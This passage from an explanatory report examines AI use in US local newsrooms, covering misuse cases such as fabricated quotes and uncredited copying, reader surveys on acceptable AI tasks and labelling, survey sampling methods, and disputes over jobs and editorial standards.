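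Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls the case an organisational failure, because the newspaper had not discussed with its staff how they should use AI. Judith Davidoff, who edits Isthmus, told The Daily Cardinal (*Madison media organizations weigh ethical AI usage in journalism*, 2025) that understaffed newsrooms lack the editors to catch misuse. Both explanations fit, because training might have stopped Korte from trusting the program, and a second editor might have caught the error anyway. Isthmus has since asked Dodds to draft a policy for its staff.

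An earlier case suggests that outsiders may be the first to notice. In 2024 CJ Baker, a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming, became suspicious of quotes from the governor and a local prosecutor in a rival newspaper, the Cody Enterprise. Fortune (2024) reports that the clearest sign was a story about the comedian Larry the Cable Guy leading a local parade. It ended with an explanation of how news stories put the most important facts first, which the AI had apparently added for the reporter. An editor who read to the end would have seen it. The Enterprise apologised and promised to prevent a repeat. Few small towns have a second newspaper whose staff might notice such problems.

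More recently, an AI company called Nota closed its network of local news sites, which it had set up to serve news deserts. Investigations had found dozens of cases in which the sites copied reporting, quotes and photographs from local journalists without credit, according to the newsletter Local News Industry Pulse. The usual check, in which an editor compares an AI draft with its source, would not have caught this, because the editor is looking for differences and a copied passage has none. The company would have had to compare each draft with what other outlets had already published and look into any matches. The copying mainly harmed the reporters who had done the work, while readers may have received accurate information.

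AI can also harm journalists' sources. Dodds told Shreiner that transcription is not a small use of AI, because uploading an interview gives the whole recording to another company. If a government whistleblower has asked for anonymity, the reporter can't be sure who might later identify the voice. Transcription is probably the most common use of AI in local newsrooms, and a sensible policy would keep interviews with anonymous sources out of AI transcription tools.

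### What readers accept

Local Media Association's *How should newsrooms use AI?* (2025) covers local readers' views on specific AI tasks in more detail than other surveys. The association ran the survey in August 2025 with Trusting News, a group that helps journalists earn trust, and received 1,417 responses from 16 states and Washington, D.C. Respondents rated 18 possible uses, eight of which are below. For each use, the remaining respondents were neutral or unsure.

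| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into other languages | 54% | 24% |
| Transcribing interviews | 49% | 31% |
| Editing for clarity, spelling and grammar | 48% | 33% |
| Summarising stories into briefs | 39% | 38% |
| Helping reporters write first drafts | 32% | 46% |
| Writing headlines | 32% | 47% |
| Creating images | 17% | 63% |
| Writing and compiling stories without human review | 6% | 85% |

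Respondents disliked some uses that newsrooms consider harmless. Slightly more of them rejected AI headlines than AI first drafts, perhaps partly because the question didn't say that an editor would choose the final headline. Nearly a third objected to AI transcription.

If their local news organisation used AI to assist its journalism, and it was "guided and verified before publication", 47.6% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable and 37.1% said they would be comfortable. Almost all (98.8%) thought it moderately or very important for a human to be involved and review the content.

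Chicago-area residents were more comfortable with limited help from AI. Edgerly and Franklin (2025), in *The Medill survey 2025*, asked 1,101 adults about two kinds of local news. For news "produced mostly by AI with some human oversight", 52% were uncomfortable and 17% comfortable. For news produced mostly by a human journalist with some help from AI, 47% were comfortable and 23% uncomfortable.

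About two thirds of college graduates were uncomfortable with news made mostly by AI, compared with 24% of people who had not finished high school. The second figure is rough because it comes from only about 80 people, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The same survey found that better-educated people are more likely to pay for local news. A publisher that saves money by having AI write its stories may therefore annoy the readers who bring in the most subscription revenue.

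Publishers also can't count on younger readers to welcome AI. Only 38% of adults under 30 were comfortable with AI-assisted news, compared with 57% of those aged 45 to 59. Edgerly and Franklin suggest that young people may know the limits of chatbots better. But people who had heard a lot about ChatGPT were more comfortable than others (53% compared with 43%), so knowledge of AI can't fully explain the difference.

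The next survey, *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026), asked 1,223 adults in the same area about particular newsroom tasks. It found widespread discomfort with using AI to write stories, create images, decide which stories to prioritise, personalise coverage and even summarise the news. Respondents were deeply sceptical about anything beyond checking spelling or grammar. Opinion seems to have hardened since 2025, but the change may come from the wording, because the earlier questions described whole articles and the later ones covered separate tasks. Either way, the discomfort with personalised coverage is awkward for local media, because recommendations and tailored newsletters are among the main ways they hope AI will bring readers back.

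The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) covers the whole country. The polling centre AP-NORC and its partners interviewed 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers in February and published the results in April. The survey asked about chatbots as a source of news rather than about newsrooms' own use of AI, so it can't show whether people would object to an AI-assisted story in their local newspaper. It does show how much trust local outlets could lose:

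| Confidence in the source's news | Local outlets | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 17% | 5% |
| Only some | 50% | 25% |
| Hardly any | 17% | 20% |
| Don't get news from it | 15% | 48% |

Most of the difference comes from people who don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, about 10% have a great deal of confidence in them and 40% have hardly any. For local outlets, both shares are about 20%. Asked which source was best at verifying facts, 32% of respondents chose local news and 10% chose chatbots. A local newspaper that publishes unchecked chatbot text gives up that advantage.

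### Recruited and random samples

These surveys reached different people. The 21 publishers in the Local Media Association's AI lab used stories, editors' columns and social media to invite their audiences to take its survey. AP-NORC used a panel recruited from randomly selected households, so nearly every household in the country had a known chance of being chosen. The 2025 Medill survey combined 795 people from a random panel with 306 from a panel that anyone could join.

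A recruited sample mostly contains people who already follow the news. About half of the Local Media Association's respondents were 65 or older, and nearly half consumed local news several times a day. In the Medill survey, 29% of adults were 60 or older and 26% followed local news that often.

Suppose regular readers make up 20% of a county and 50% of them accept AI summaries, compared with 25% of other residents. The true share for the county is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25%, or 30%. If a newspaper's own survey gets 90% of its responses from regular readers, it will report about 48%. With ten times as many responses from the same mix of people, the estimate would be more precise but still about 48%.

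Medill Local News Initiative's *Insights on Chicago's Local Media Consumers* (2026) uses such a large sample. Thirty-eight outlets gathered 6,116 responses through their own newsletters, websites and podcasts, five times as many as in Medill's 2026 survey of the area. Each outlet can learn a lot from these responses about the age and habits of its audience, but the smaller survey is a better guide to Chicago as a whole.

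Random samples have weaknesses too. Only 7.2% of the adults AP-NORC originally selected ended up in the survey, because some refused to join the panel and others ignored the invitation to this survey. Pollsters give extra weight to groups that answered less often, such as young men, but that can't fully correct for the absence of people who dislike surveys.

Which sample is better depends on the purpose. A newspaper that wants to keep its subscribers should ask its own readers, while one that hopes to attract new readers needs to hear from people who have never visited its site. Existing readers may well be more cautious about AI. Discomfort with AI-assisted journalism was about twice as high in the Local Media Association's survey as in Medill's, although the questions differed and the Association's respondents were much older.

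### Should newsrooms label AI?

In the Local Media Association's survey, 97.8% of respondents wanted to know if the newsroom had used AI. In *As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting*, Toff (2025) surveyed a random sample of 1,128 adults in March 2025, and only about half considered labels essential even when journalists had verified the content. About 58% wanted newsrooms to set clear ethical guidelines before using AI, a fifth said newsrooms should never use it, and 2% wanted them to prioritise experiments even if they made mistakes.

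But labels can make readers trust a story less. In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2025), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed randomly chosen groups the same real AI-generated news articles with and without a label. People trusted the labelled articles less, though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who trusted the news most and knew most about journalism. They are probably a local newspaper's best customers and also the people most likely to want a label. In Toff's survey, 85% to 90% of the people who knew most about journalism considered disclosure at least somewhat important, compared with just over half of those who knew least.

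In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it, whether it was true or false, and even if a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling it "false". Part of the problem is how readers understood the label. Altay and Gilardi found that they assumed AI had written the whole text without supervision.

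A more specific label might therefore do less damage. Toff and Simon found that the loss of trust largely disappeared when the article also listed its sources. In the Local Media Association's survey, 68.5% said a clear explanation of what AI did and didn't do would help build trust, while 14.5% wanted to know only that AI was used. A useful note might say that AI drafted a report from the recording of a council meeting, name the editor who checked the votes and quotations, and say where to find the recording. It would be unwise to put a general AI label on every story in which a program corrected the spelling, since readers would distrust all of them.

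A newsroom might be tempted to say nothing. In terms of trust alone, hiding AI use pays only if

chance of being found out × trust lost if found out < trust lost by labelling.

Being exposed for using AI seems to damage trust more than disclosing it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which covers 13 experiments in settings such as workplaces and classrooms, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less for admitting to using AI, and less still if a third party revealed it. Suppose a label lowers trust by 2 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Hiding AI use would then preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. That chance is rising, since Russell and colleagues were able to check more than 1,500 newspapers from outside with a detector.

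Readers also can't easily protect themselves. When the AP-NORC survey asked adults whether they were confident they could tell AI-generated content from human work, 18% said this described them very or extremely well, and 40% said it did not. A label gives readers information they would otherwise lack, which is a good reason to use one even if the newspaper loses some trust. Almost none of the AI articles in Russell and colleagues' check had a label.

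After the Cody case, Alex Mahadevan of Poynter told Wyoming Public Media (2024) that every newsroom should publish a policy listing what staff may and may not do with AI, and the consequences of misuse. Such a policy would be fairer to staff as well as readers, because reporters can hardly follow a rule that the company has not written down.

### Has AI cost local journalists their jobs?

Local newspapers have cut many jobs in 2026, but little evidence connects the cuts with AI. Michigan Public (2026) reports that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution laid off about 15% of its staff. At the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, the union says that new owners cut 40% of the newsroom after buying the newspaper shortly before it was due to close. Michigan Public places these cuts in the context of financial stress and consolidation, as large owners buy newspapers and cut costs. Poynter reports that McClatchy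 made further layoffs before it announced its plan to put AI agents into the daily work of its newsrooms. At McClatchy, at least, AI looks more like a response to having fewer staff than the original reason for the cuts.

Layoffs are an incomplete measure of job losses, though, because a publisher can also shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave. If a newsroom of 20 loses a tenth of its staff each year and replaces only half of them, it will have 15 or 16 people after five years without laying anyone off. If managers leave posts empty because AI now drafts the routine stories, those job losses won't be announced. Patch's expansion to thousands more communities without extra staff may be another hidden effect on jobs, although Patch might never have hired people to cover those places.

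There is also little evidence that AI has given reporters more time to report. The best-known claim comes from Cleveland.com and The Plain Dealer, where AI writes some stories from reporters' notes. The editor, Chris Quinn, wrote in a column that this freed about one workday a week for the reporters involved, which they spent interviewing people and meeting sources. But this is a manager's estimate, and no one has published a count of interviews or original stories before and after the change.

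### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Fran Wills of the LMC wants publishers to use the time AI saves for reporting or new services, not only to cut jobs. Readers are fairly open to this. In the Local Media Association's survey, 42.1% would support careful use of AI if it let journalists cover more stories, meet more people and ask better questions, and another 33.2% were unsure. The question was conditional on these benefits, so support would probably be lower if readers doubted that the time would go to reporting.

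Wills's advice is hard to follow for a publisher that is losing money. If the publisher uses the saved hours for reporting, it can't also cut them from the payroll to make up for lost advertising, so it has to find that money elsewhere.

Newsroom unions object to poor standards as well as to job losses. David Carson leads the union that represents 52 employees at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, another Lee newspaper. He told Gateway Journalism Review that managers had described a project called Community, in which AI-generated material would be published on the website with no plan for a person to read it first. Carson compared this to Russian roulette because he expected the AI to eventually publish something that embarrassed the company or got it sued. This is the union's account of a meeting, but if it is accurate, Lee was planning to skip the kind of review that was missing when Korte's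 story reached a front page. It is also unclear who would be held responsible for an automated page, whereas a reporter who misuses AI can lose their job.

After the Sun-Times ran the summer reading list, the paper's union complained that AI-generated material had appeared beside its members' work. Readers don't usually distinguish a supplement from the rest of the newspaper, so the mistake damaged the reputation of reporters who had no part in it.

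The dispute at The Baltimore Sun is about control. In The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can't get journalists to lower their standards*, reporters represented by the union said that management had hired new reporters and suppressed dissent over declining standards. One former reporter, Maddi O'Neill, lost her job after criticising a story in an internal chat. According to the article's full title, the newspaper then turned to generative AI. Even someone who sides with management can understand the reporters' worry, because a journalist can tell an editor that the facts do not support an assignment, but a language model will usually write the story anyway.

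Wills and the unions both want people to check AI's work and want the time it saves to go to journalism. They differ mainly in that Wills offers advice, which a publisher can ignore whenever money runs short, while a union would want the promise in a contract. The contract could require notice before the company introduces a new tool, a named person to read everything before publication, and a regular count of filled reporting posts at the newspaper. The count would cost almost nothing and would show staff and readers whether the saved hours were going into reporting.
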